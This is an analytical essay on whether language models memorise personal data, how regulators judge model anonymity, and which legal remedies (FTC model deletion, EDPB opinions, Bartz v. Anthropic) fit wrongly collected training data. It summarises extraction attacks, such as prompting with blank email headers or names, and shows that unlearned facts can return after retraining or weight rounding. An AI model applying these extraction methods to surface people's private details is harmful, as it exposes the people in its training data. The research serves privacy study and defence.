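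In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 32 languages on mGPT, a family of multilingual models, and also asked for people's details by name. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test that needed no information about anyone. The researchers gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, a blank email header 5,000 times and counted the addresses in its replies that appeared in its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) covers LLaDA, a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned it on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and compared emails it had seen with emails it had not.

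| Model | What the researchers supplied | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 19.6% of email addresses, 14.2% of IP addresses, 3.3% of US phone numbers without a country code |
| mGPT, 13 billion | The 100 preceding tokens | 1.08% of email addresses, 0.23% of phone numbers |
| mGPT, 13 billion | A question with the person's name | 0.06% of email addresses, under 0.01% of phone numbers |
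| GPT-J, 6 billion | A blank email header, 5,000 times | 374 different real Enron addresses |
| LLaDA, 8 billion, fine-tuned on Enron emails | Surrounding text, in the most successful set-up for email addresses | 6.33% of email addresses it had seen and 0.11% of those it had not |

Luo and colleagues think most earlier estimates of how much personal data models memorise are too high. If a passage names a person and their employer, a model can work out the person's work email address without having seen it. The researchers measured how much each item overlapped with its prompt. The overlap averaged 90 per cent for the email addresses that mGPT got right and 50 per cent for those it got wrong. It got almost none right when the overlap was below 50 per cent. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

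This is a good objection to the Pythia result, which doesn't separate memorisation from guessing, but it doesn't explain the other two results. A blank header contains no clue to anyone's address, and LLaDA recovered addresses in its training data more than fifty times as often as addresses outside it. Models do memorise personal data, but this is probably concentrated in material that appeared many times in training or was used for fine-tuning.

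The row where researchers asked for details by name matters most for Ruth, because a stranger would do the same. The model gave the right email address six times in 10,000. These tests did not cover home addresses, but *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found many in the C4 corpus, along with birthdays and email addresses, and identifies all three as especially prone to leak from current models. Its researchers queried Meta's Llama 3.2 with prompts asking for such details.

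Even low rates can affect many people. The privacy researcher Ted, in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, points out that failing to protect 0.01 per cent of the people in a web-scale dataset puts half a million at risk. He adds that attacks keep improving, so a test can only show the minimum a model has memorised. The models in the table are small and mostly old. Current commercial models are far larger, which tends to increase memorisation, but their developers can remove duplicates from the training data and train the models to decline requests for personal data. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger without seeing the training data.

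### Recall, inference and live search

When a chatbot gives a correct fact about Ruth, the fact may have come from her page during training, from clues in the conversation, or from a page the chatbot had just opened.

**Recall** requires that her information was in the training data and that the weights kept it. Her old address is the clearest example, because nobody could guess it from her name and job.

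Through **inference**, a model can produce facts about Ruth that weren't in its training data. If a colleague pastes in a message where Ruth mentions drowsiness, a driving restriction and the name of her medicine, a chatbot may well suggest epilepsy. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich gave language models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. Inference can also produce confident errors. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI* (2025), the German law professor Pesch criticises the legal debate for concentrating on extraction when models also invent false facts about people, including people who never appeared in the training data.

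A chatbot that uses live search draws on what is currently online. Its operator can often show which page an answer came from, and search engines already have procedures for removing results about a person.

Deleting the college's page helps only with live search. Removing Ruth's data from the training corpus would keep the model from recalling her address, but it would not stop a chatbot from drawing conclusions from a pasted message. A tester can distinguish recall from search by switching off web access and asking again. To tell recall from inference, the tester can remove the clues or ask about comparable people whom the model cannot have seen, as the LLaDA researchers did with unseen emails.

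### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for access to their personal data or for its deletion. If a trained model contains no personal data, those rights apply only to the training corpus, what users type and the model's answers. The Hamburg data protection authority took this view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024).

The authority's argument begins with how models break up text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record only how often such fragments go together in various contexts. The EU's Court of Justice has treated codes such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The authority thinks that neither the fragments nor the relations between them do this. It also argues that an answer matching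 facts about a real person may be a coincidence, and that extracting personal data properly takes expertise, money and access to the training data. It therefore considers extraction a disproportionate effort that may even be illegal under German law.

The technical half of this argument is too broad, because Ruth's address would be just as unreadable in a compressed file. The authority anticipates a similar objection about encryption and replies that a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing restores a whole corpus from a model. That is true, but Ruth can have a complaint even if the whole corpus can't be recovered. If one prompt reliably produces her address, the weights contain enough to identify where she lives. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the corresponding legal argument that a model which has memorised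 personal data is itself personal data. VISCHER takes a position between the two, that the model holds the memorised items in a disguised form, that the prompt is the key, and that whether anyone is likely to use that key depends on the application.

The EDPB rejected a blanket answer in Opinion 28/2024, five months after the Hamburg paper. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and information can relate to a person even when nobody can read it directly. A model counts as anonymous only if it meets two conditions for every person whose data went into training:

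1. the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, is insignificant;
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too.

Both conditions take account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A regulator may therefore apply stricter tests to a model that anyone can download than to one that only a company's employees can access. A model designed to provide personal data, such as one that imitates someone's voice, can never be anonymous. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the testers tried.

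The formula for repeated attempts fits the first condition well. "Insignificant" doesn't mean zero, and the opinion sets no numerical threshold, but a developer has to consider both how often an attempt succeeds and how many attempts are realistic.

Hamburg's position has become unclear. In May 2025 the Hamburg authority told Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that nobody can currently remove its influence. Data can influence a model without being stored in it, since a passage can improve a model's grammar and leave none of its content behind. But Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that the authority explicitly gave up its 2024 view at the Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training.

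Other German opinion remains divided. The federal data protection regulator (BfDI) said in its consultation that models generally cannot be made reliably anonymous. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises the 30 responses the regulator evaluated. A sixth held that language models are always anonymous, a sixth that they never are, and two thirds wanted the risk judged case by case. More than half of all responses came from business, so the split reflects who took part as well as the merits of each position.

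### The 2026 draft on anonymisation

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) give a more detailed method. Data is safely anonymous if it passes three tests: it contains no unique record of one person, nobody can link it with other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis. Inference is usually the test that matters for AI models, because a model has no separate records to isolate.

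The board gives the example "Green is a popular colour". Somebody may infer from this statement that Connor likes green, but that doesn't make it personal data about him, since the inference rests on facts about people in general. In the same way, a model that links a certain medicine with epilepsy doesn't contain Ruth's diagnosis just because a user can apply the link to her.

To decide whether an inference depends on a person's data, the board would ideally trace how the inference was made. Where that is impossible, it suggests comparing two versions of the data, one made with the person's records and one without. If a model produces Ruth's address only when her résumé was in the corpus, the address came from her data. Retraining a large model to test one résumé is far too expensive, but testing the model on items it did and did not see in training, as with LLaDA, is a cheaper approximation.

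Several other points in the draft weaken Hamburg's argument about effort:

- **One person is enough.** A dataset is anonymous only if re-identification is unlikely for everybody in it. The board allows separate treatment of the identifiable part, but a developer cannot easily split a model.
- **Illegality isn't always a barrier.** The board presumes that people obey the law but drops the presumption where there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't.
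- **Costs are falling.** The board expects AI agents to reduce the time and money that re-identification takes.
- **Lack of motive proves little.** Motives change, and people also identify others by accident.

In the developers' favour, the board says an attack has to give an answer that somebody can rely on. Its example is an organisation that infers all its employees' salaries. If only one result is reliably correct and the organisation can't tell which, it has identified nobody. The same reasoning covers the stranger with a list of 1,000 addresses, provided none of them stands out.

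According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft also allows the same dataset to be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A hospital that runs a model behind strict controls might therefore have a better claim that the model is anonymous than a company that publishes the weights. But if the holder is likely to pass the data to somebody who can identify people, the data is personal for the holder too.

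On the current evidence, a general-purpose model trained on the open web is unlikely to pass the test for everyone in its corpus, and Ted sees no realistic circumstances in which one would. That conclusion is about the model as a whole and doesn't establish whether the model holds anything about Ruth.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Attribution methods are meant to link a model's answer to particular training documents, and the most direct one is to look for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long runs of words that also occur in a model's answer. It covers trillions of tokens and shows the matching documents within seconds. Its developers warn that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

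Such a search would work well for Ruth's address. An address is distinctive, so a match on one page would be strong evidence that the model's answer came from that page. A common sentence about drowsiness would match thousands of pages, and a paraphrase of her forum post might match none. So the details that most clearly identify someone are often the easiest to trace.

Other methods estimate influence, meaning how much the probability of an answer would have changed if training had given a passage more or less weight. These methods could in principle catch paraphrases. In 2024 Google researchers applied one to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. The most influential passages often didn't state the fact in the answer, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. A developer who uses influence to find what shaped an answer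 may therefore not find where a fact about a person came from.

All these methods need the full corpus, so outsiders can rarely use them on commercial models. A developer can still search its own corpus on a person's behalf. Ted argues that this should be the minimum response to a request for access, because keyword search over large datasets is a solved problem.

Developers could also make facts traceable by labeling every training document with its source and training the model to cite the label with the fact. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the Allen Institute tried this in 2024 with invented biographies, and it worked on that small scale once they varied the wording of the documents. Nobody has shown that it works on a web-sized corpus, and a model could cite a wrong label as confidently as it gives a wrong address.

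Even a perfect trace may not reach the original wrong. A search for Ruth's forum post might lead only to an open blog, and somebody would still have to find out how the text got there.

### Removing one person's data

The sure way to remove a person's data is to train a new model without it. Ted suggests that developers do this gradually by finding the person's data now, telling her where it is, and leaving it out of the next training run. Until then, they can filter the model's answers. In the BfDI's consultation, three quarters of the views on deletion favoured filters and similar measures around the model, and only 4 per cent described unlearning as usable.

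Privacy World objects that filters don't reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stays in the weights and the filter only stops it from showing. This is persuasive for a model that anyone can download, since users can leave the filter out, but too strong for a model that the company keeps on its own servers. If a filter there reliably withholds Ruth's address, she is much safer, although she depends on the company to maintain the filter.

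Unlearning is meant to remove information by changing a model's weights, without retraining it from scratch. One common technique reverses the usual training on the passages to be forgotten, which makes the model less likely to produce them, and uses ordinary training on other text to preserve its other abilities. Even if the model then fails every direct question about the targeted facts, its weights may still contain them.

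In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from a model. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and asked about the others. The model recovered 88 per cent of its earlier accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, which should not have happened if the information had gone. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that supposedly forgotten knowledge could return without retraining. They stored each weight with fewer digits, a routine way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. On average, models that had kept 21 per cent of the knowledge after unlearning then produced 83 per cent of it, because unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding reversed many of the changes.

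Results improved in 2025, when Bruce W. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate one that had been through unlearning. The new model copied the behaviour but not the hidden remnants, and the facts were much harder to bring back. The method still takes a large fraction of the compute needed for a full training run, which is hard to justify for one person's request but might be reasonable for thousands of requests handled together.

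Removing material before training also works well. In another 2025 experiment, researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of a corpus, and the model trained on it resisted 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach it that material. Both projects dealt with whole subjects, whereas an address is a single string, and some copies of it may be missed. One respondent to the BfDI's consultation compared the problem to deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse from a corpus that is still full of references to him.

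Pesch warns that removing one person's data from a model may make other people's data easier to extract. A developer that acts on Ruth's request should therefore test whether the new version still produces her address and what it reveals about everyone else.

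## Arguments for and against inherited taint

Suppose a developer registers on the patient forum under a false name, copies every post and trains a model on them, along with billions of other pages. When Ruth Keane complains, the developer deletes its copy of the forum but keeps selling the model, because nobody can reliably remove her post from the weights and retraining would cost too much. Supporters of inherited taint think the developer has deleted only what it no longer needed and kept what it wanted all along. Opponents think the model contains nothing of Ruth's that she could reasonably ask to have back.

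### The argument and its weak points

The taint argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The collecting wronged people.
2. The model is a product of that collecting.
3. Anyone who uses the model continues the wrong or profits from it.
4. So the law should bar or limit the model's use.

Whether the collecting wronged anyone depends on the page. Copying the forum post Ruth wrote under a false name probably wronged her, and copying her work profile probably didn't. A defender of inherited taint can reply that one wrong is enough, as one stolen painting is enough to get a museum into trouble. But the museum has to return the painting and doesn't have to close. By that analogy, one wrong would not condemn the whole model. Ruth's complaint is also separate from the forum owner's. A newspaper can settle its complaint about a crawler for a licence fee, but paying the forum's owner would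 not settle Ruth's.

One objection to the claim that the model is a product of the scraping is that each person's contribution is tiny. If Ruth's post is 700 tokens long and the corpus has 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta reported for its Llama 3 models, her share is one part in 21 billion. Without her post, the model would be practically the same. The usual reply is that this is true of every page, yet there would be no model without the pages. Similarly, a bank clerk who steals one cent from each of a million accounts takes $10,000, although no customer would miss the cent.

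The clerk's $10,000 consists entirely of stolen cents, however, while a model also depends on lawful pages, engineers' work and a great deal of computing. The case for inherited taint therefore depends on how much the wrongly collected pages contribute together. Fan and colleagues' experiment with opted-out sites suggests that this varies by subject, with the clearest loss in medicine. A model's skill with medical questions might therefore be a product of objectionable collecting even if its grammar is not.

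Using a model trained on scraped data can continue the original wrong or merely profit from it, and these are different accusations. If a chatbot gives strangers Ruth's address, each answer exposes her again, whoever operates the chatbot. If the model has retained nothing about her, using it doesn't expose her further, and the only accusation left is profit. That accusation is fair against the developer who lied to get into the forum, much weaker against a hospital that licenses the model to summarise letters, and weaker still against the nurse who reads the summaries. A defender of inherited taint can answer that someone who buys a stolen bicycle didn't steal it either, yet we still ask what he knew and how carefully he checked. But those questions concern the buyer's own conduct, so he doesn't inherit the thief's fault just by buying the bicycle.

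Even if all three premises are true, a ban doesn't follow. Someone who profits from a wrong might instead have to pay for it, hand over the gain or repair the damage. The law has several established rules for things that came from a wrongful source, and they differ in what they take away and when they stop applying.

### Evidence from an unlawful search

US courts generally exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unconstitutional search, along with evidence the search led to. In 1939 Justice Felix Frankfurter called such evidence the fruit of the poisonous tree. An early case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), closely resembles deleting a dataset but keeping the model trained on it. Federal officers unlawfully seized a company's papers and photographed them. After a judge made them return the originals, the government used what it had learned to demand the same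 papers by subpoena, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it.

The Court has never treated the poison as permanent, and each of the three main exceptions has a counterpart in AI training.

Under the **independent source** doctrine, evidence the police obtained illegally is admissible if they also obtained it lawfully. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents broke into a warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, left, and obtained a warrant without mentioning the break-in. The Court held that the drugs could be used if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway. Similarly, a developer could point to its licensed copy of an article it had once scraped. If a member had pasted Ruth's post onto an open blog, a crawler's copy of the blog would be a separate source, though Ruth would probably still consider it tainted.

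**Inevitable discovery.** In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective improperly persuaded a murder suspect to lead him to the victim's body. The Court admitted the evidence because volunteers were already searching nearby and would have found her. The same reasoning applies well to general knowledge, since a model trained without Ruth's post would still have learned from other pages that a certain epilepsy medicine causes drowsiness. It does not apply to the fact that Ruth takes the medicine, which appears only in her post.

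Under the attenuation doctrine, courts can admit evidence if its connection to the wrong has become weak enough. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man without good grounds, found that he had an outstanding arrest warrant, searched him and found drugs. The Court considered how much time had passed, what had intervened and how flagrant the misconduct was, and it admitted the evidence. Similarly, filtering a web page, mixing it with billions of other passages and training for months all weaken its connection to a model's answer. Registering under a false name to reach the page would count against attenuation, because it makes the misconduct more flagrant.

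The comparison with the exclusionary rule has limits. The rule restrains the government, so evidence that a private person stole is usually admissible, and only someone whose own rights the police violated can invoke it. A judge can also exclude a bag of drugs and let the rest of the trial go ahead, but nobody can remove one forum post from a trained model and leave the rest unchanged. The rule's purpose still applies well to AI training. The Supreme Court excludes evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and in *Herring v. United States* (2009) it declined to do so over an isolated clerical mistake because the deterrence would have been too slight to justify losing the evidence. On that reasoning, a developer who lied to enter a forum deserves a harsher remedy than one whose crawler picked up the same post by accident.

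### Giving up the gain

Restitution is the branch of law that makes people hand over what they gained at someone else's expense, even if the victim lost nothing. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), a company in Washington state used a neighbour's egg-washing machine without asking him. The machine was in storage and he had no use for it at the time, but the court still made the company pay him for the labour it had saved. So a developer cannot answer Ruth merely by saying that she lost nothing from the copying.

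Courts limit the payment to the part of the gain that came from the wrongdoing. When a film studio copied a play, the Supreme Court in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940) upheld an award of one fifth of the film's profits, since the actors, the director and others had earned the rest. If we divide $10 billion in model profits equally among the training tokens, Ruth's share is 47 cents. A forum with 100,000 posts as long as hers would get about $47,000. This method is crude, because scarce medical writing may be worth more per token than shopping pages, but no sensible weighting would make her share large enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

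In the Michigan case *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man who believed he had permission cut timber worth $25 on another's land and made it into barrel hoops worth about $700. The court held that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and would owe only the value of the timber. A deliberate thief would have had no such protection. By analogy, a developer who had followed every rule on an open website could make a good case for keeping a model trained on its data.

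Restitution suits authors and publishers, who sell their writing and mainly want to be paid, but it suits Ruth badly. She never offered her medical history for sale, and paying her doesn't stop a chatbot from repeating that she has epilepsy. Restitution also often can't reach later buyers, because someone who buys in good faith, for value and without notice of the wrong can usually keep what they bought.

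### The FTC's orders to delete algorithms

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than restitution by requiring some companies to delete both wrongly obtained data and the models they built with it. This remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for surrendering wrongful gains. Lee, a US law professor, counts at least ten such cases in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025). The table shows four of them.

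| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the order required |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It obtained Facebook users' data through an app by deception | Delete the data and any algorithms or equations that originated from it, within ten days |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It used photographs in its storage app to develop facial recognition and misled users about this | Delete photographs from closed accounts within 30 days. Within 90 days, delete face vectors made without consent and all models developed with users' biometric data |
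| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | They collected health data from children without proper parental consent | Delete the data, unless parents later agreed, and any models developed with it. Pay $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | It used a facial recognition system unfairly on shoppers | Delete the data and any models derived from it, and ask outside companies that had received the data to do the same |

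The Cambridge Analytica case resembles the taking of semi-public data more than the other three cases do. The app gathered information from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends, who had shared theirs with those people but never used the app. The FTC's *Final Order* also forbade the company to receive "any benefit" from the information or anything derived from it, which is close to a legal version of the taint argument's third premise. The case is a weak precedent because the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and, as the Benton Institute recounts, did not respond to the complaint.

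Everalbum shows that a company can carry out an order to delete its models. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted them. The FTC had been more lenient before. Weil (2021), another law firm, notes that Google and YouTube had kept the algorithms they trained on children's data, and describes the Everalbum order as a new use of the poisonous-tree doctrine. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who welcomed the change because earlier violators had kept technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data". His point is a good one, because a company that wants data only for training loses nothing if it has to delete the data afterwards but keeps the model.

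The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* requires the deletion of any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. It sets no minimum share, and it doesn't exempt models developed only with photographs of users who had agreed. A company with one app and a few specialised models could manage that. If the same wording were applied to a model trained on the web, Ruth's post alone would require the model's deletion.

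The later cases extended the remedy. In the Justice Department's announcement of the WW order, FTC chair Lina Khan said the companies had to destroy any algorithms derived from the children's data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that deletion might become a standard penalty even where the models were not the real issue. Rite Aid had bought its system from another company, and Lee observes that the models it had to delete could differ from the one that had caused the harm.

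Lee's wider criticism is that an order to delete a model may hurt customers who did nothing wrong and barely affect the company at fault, because one company often builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells a service based on it. This objection is strong for general-purpose models, on which thousands of businesses may rely. The remedy also has less legal authority behind it than the list of cases suggests. Cambridge Analytica didn't defend itself and the other three companies settled, so none of these orders tested whether the FTC could impose deletion on a developer that contested it. All four cases concerned data from a particular app or shop, and none involved a general crawl of the web.

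### Three scenarios in European law

European regulators can also order a company to erase a model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists this as a last resort, after a fine, a temporary limit on processing and the erasure of part of a dataset. A regulator has to weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. The regulators that ordered Clearview to delete its database had an easier decision because the faces were the product.

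The Irish regulator asked the board whether training a model unlawfully makes its later use unlawful too. The board answered with three scenarios, which we can apply to the developer that copied the patient forum.

**The same developer uses the model, and personal data remains in it.** If a regulator orders the developer to erase Ruth's data, the developer can't keep using that data in the model. Otherwise, how unlawful training affects later use depends on the case. Training a model and offering it to the public may be separate activities with separate purposes, in which case each needs its own justification. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to justify offering the model, the unlawful training counts against the developer in the balancing test, partly because people may not expect the later use.

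**A different organisation uses the model, and personal data remains in it.** Suppose a Cork hospital licenses the model. It has to check appropriately that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to build it. The board suggests asking where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough when the hospital's use is riskier for the people in the data. Filters that the hospital can't remove count in its favour. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the board does not regard this declaration as conclusive.

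If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the original fault should not affect whether running it is lawful. If the hospital then types in patients' letters, the GDPR applies to the processing of those letters, but the fault in the training doesn't make that processing unlawful.

Of the four comparisons, this one fits AI models best, because it makes the consequences depend on what the model retains, who is using it and what they could have found out. However, Velli (2025) notes in a short commentary, *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, that the opinion doesn't cover the special rules on sensitive data, which matter most for Ruth's forum post. The opinion is also limited to training without a legal basis, so it doesn't cover developers who had a basis but failed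 to tell people.

The treatment of anonymous models could also seem to reward laundering. A developer might scrape a forum unlawfully, train a model on it, prove that the model retains nothing about anyone, and sell it freely. The board's partial answer is that regulators can still act against the original scraping, and it mentions erasing the model as one possible measure. A regulator could therefore, in principle, order the deletion of a model that is lawful to run, though this would be hard to justify as proportionate. For now the problem is mostly theoretical, because a general-purpose model is unlikely to pass the anonymity test for everyone in its training data.

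Italian law has something closer to an exclusionary rule. The EDPB mentions in a footnote that, under Italy's data protection code, nobody may use personal data that was processed in breach of the rules. The provision applies to personal data, so whether it covers a model depends on whether the model contains any.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

A dispute about books has produced the fullest American ruling on wrongful sources and AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued in the federal court for northern California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from a collection called the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup, who also decided the Bright Data case, considered each use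 separately in June 2025:

- **Training** was fair use. He compared it to a person learning to write by reading, and thought the result highly transformative, meaning that it served a new and different purpose.
- **Scanning the bought books** was fair use too, since each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed.
- **Keeping the pirated books as a permanent library** was not. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding not to train on them, and buying a copy later did not excuse having stolen one earlier.

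Alsup found the pirated library unlawful but the training lawful, which counts against taint, though not conclusively. He doubted that anyone could ever justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was for sale, even if they used it at once for a fair purpose and then discarded it. He did not have to decide this, because Anthropic had kept the library for other purposes. He also assumed that the models had memorised books almost word for word, and still found the training fair. An important reason was that nobody alleged that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had given users infringing text. If it had, he said, the authors would have a different case.

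Anthropic settled before the trial on the pirated library, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires it to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate collections, and any copies that originate from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic may keep its scans of the printed books. In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild told the IAPP that the files had to be destroyed so that nobody would use them again by mistake.

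The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to do anything to its models. Read literally, its phrase "any copies that originate from the torrented copies" might include a model that had memorised a book. But the agreement also contains a statement by Anthropic that no part of either pirated collection was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained various models on portions of both collections. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. The statement doesn't cover unreleased models or Books3, a third pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded in 2021. When Alsup ruled, the two sides were still disputing a spreadsheet of training mixes that Anthropic had handed over and then taken back.

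One author objected to the settlement because she wanted the AI models deleted. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, overruled the objection in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July. The judge found that the request went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it, and cited Anthropic's statement about its released models. She did not rule that courts cannot order a model's deletion. Copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, but whether a model counts as one remains open. The Authors Guild stresses that authors gave up only claims about copying up to 25 August 2025 and can still sue over a model's output. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

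On Anthropic's account, the models it sold had never been trained on the two collections at issue, so the settlement didn't have to resolve whether a model inherits the fault when its training data was wrongly collected. The case is also an imperfect guide for Ruth, because fair use depends heavily on whether the copying damages the market for a work, and her forum post has no market. Copying it could therefore be fair use and still expose her as a patient.

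### If every model is tainted

A strict version of taint would condemn nearly all large models, because they have learned from broad crawls of the web, and any such crawl contains pages like Ruth's résumé or a stolen document that somebody reposted. If one such page taints a model, the rule treats a developer who carefully excluded health forums the same as one who broke into them, and gives neither a reason to take more care next time. That is a serious defect in a rule meant to improve behaviour. Being universal doesn't excuse a practice, but the remedy has to distinguish between better and worse versions of it.

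Deleting a model can also do more harm than good. The hospital loses its software, and the patients whose letters it summarised get slower replies. The developer will probably train a replacement on much the same web and run up another enormous computing bill, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one or a university. If the deleted model had retained nothing about Ruth, she gains only the knowledge that the developer was penalised. If the developer had published the weights, other people will still have copies.

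The main reply to these objections is that deleting models deters companies. Fines alone may not deter a company that expects the model to earn more than the fine, and an order to delete the dataset comes too late to matter once the model is trained. Chopra's argument therefore still holds, but it supports threatening to delete models more than routinely deleting them. It also depends on companies getting caught, and a company that could lose its model if a wrongful source were proved has one more reason to keep no records.

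A duty to document sources would reduce that incentive, provided that missing records count against the developer. Alsup did something similar in *Bartz*, where Anthropic had resisted disclosing which books it used for training. Because the company had the burden of proving fair use, he held the gaps in the evidence against it. A regulator could likewise presume that a developer had no right to health data whose source it can't identify.

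Graded remedies address much of the complaint about cost. A regulator can require the developer to delete the wrongly collected files, filter the model's answers, leave the data out of the next model, pay compensation, retrain or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. Since developers replace their models often, banning the data from the next version is much cheaper than recalling the current one, and it still stops the developer from benefiting indefinitely. The main weakness is delay, because people whose data was scraped have to rely on filters until the new model arrives. The exclusionary rule suggests that the remedy should be harsher the more deliberate the wrong was and the more closely it is connected to what the model does.

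Later users' innocence is a good reason not to punish them, but it doesn't excuse them from asking about a model's sources. A hospital can't inspect 15 trillion tokens of training data, but it can ask for a list of sources, search for rulings against the developer, and refuse the model if the developer won't answer. If large customers did this routinely, developers would have a commercial reason to keep their sources clean, without a regulator having to delete anything. A customer who checked properly and learned of a fault only later should get time to change suppliers.

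### The whole model, one ability or one fact

Much of the disagreement disappears if we say exactly what the taint is supposed to be on.

Deleting a whole model is reasonable when the model depends on the wrongly collected material. If a company copied the patient forum to build a tool that detects epilepsy from the way people write, the tool would not exist without it. Everalbum's models were a similar case, and deletion suited them. Deletion is hard to justify for a general chatbot when the forum is a millionth of its training data.

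One ability may come largely from a wrongful source even if the rest of the model doesn't. For example, a developer might train a general model on the open web and then fine-tune it on the forum so that it answers patients more sympathetically. Developers usually keep the version from before fine-tuning, so a regulator could make the developer go back to it, which costs far less than retraining from scratch. If the forum was mixed into the main training run, there is no such version to go back to, and the developer would have to show by comparison how much the forum contributed to the ability.

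A single fact, such as Ruth's diagnosis, can be harmful wherever it came from and however little it added to the model. One part in 21 billion of a corpus is enough for her employer to learn that she has epilepsy. Deleting the model would still be excessive if a filter or a later retraining can keep the fact from reaching anyone.

Medicine offers a precedent for keeping the general benefit of something taken without consent while limiting access to the personal information in it. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from a cancer patient, Henrietta Lacks, without asking her. The cells kept multiplying, and laboratories around the world have used them ever since, including for vaccine research. Few people now argue that those laboratories should destroy them. But when researchers published the cells' genome in 2013, which could reveal health risks in her living relatives, the family objected.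 The US National Institutes of Health then agreed to restrict access to the sequence and include family members in reviewing requests.

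## Should the source of training data limit what a model says about people

The agreement over Henrietta Lacks's genome let laboratories keep her cells but restricted access to the genome data, which revealed information about her family. A developer can similarly keep selling a model while limiting what it outputs. The developer then needs a rule for which facts about Ruth Keane the model may output, and one option is to base it on how each fact was obtained.

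### Four rules for disclosing facts about people

Most proposals come down to one of these rules:

- The access rule lets a model repeat anything that strangers could already reach.
- The source rule has it withhold facts that came from a gated or wrongful source.
- The context rule has it judge whether each disclosure suits the person described, the person asking and the purpose.
- The harm rule has it withhold only what is likely to harm someone.

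The access rule treats a chatbot like a library. Librarians don't ask why a reader wants an old newspaper, and refusing to repeat an open page achieves little if the asker can find it with a search engine. Many academics work on the same principle. Orrù cites a review of 132 studies of social media posts and blogs, two thirds of which did not discuss ethics. Researchers who did justify using the posts mostly pointed out that the posts were public. The rule's worst result is that a chatbot would give Ruth's home address to the man who met her once. To find it himself, he would have to guess that a college where she trained still has her résumé online.

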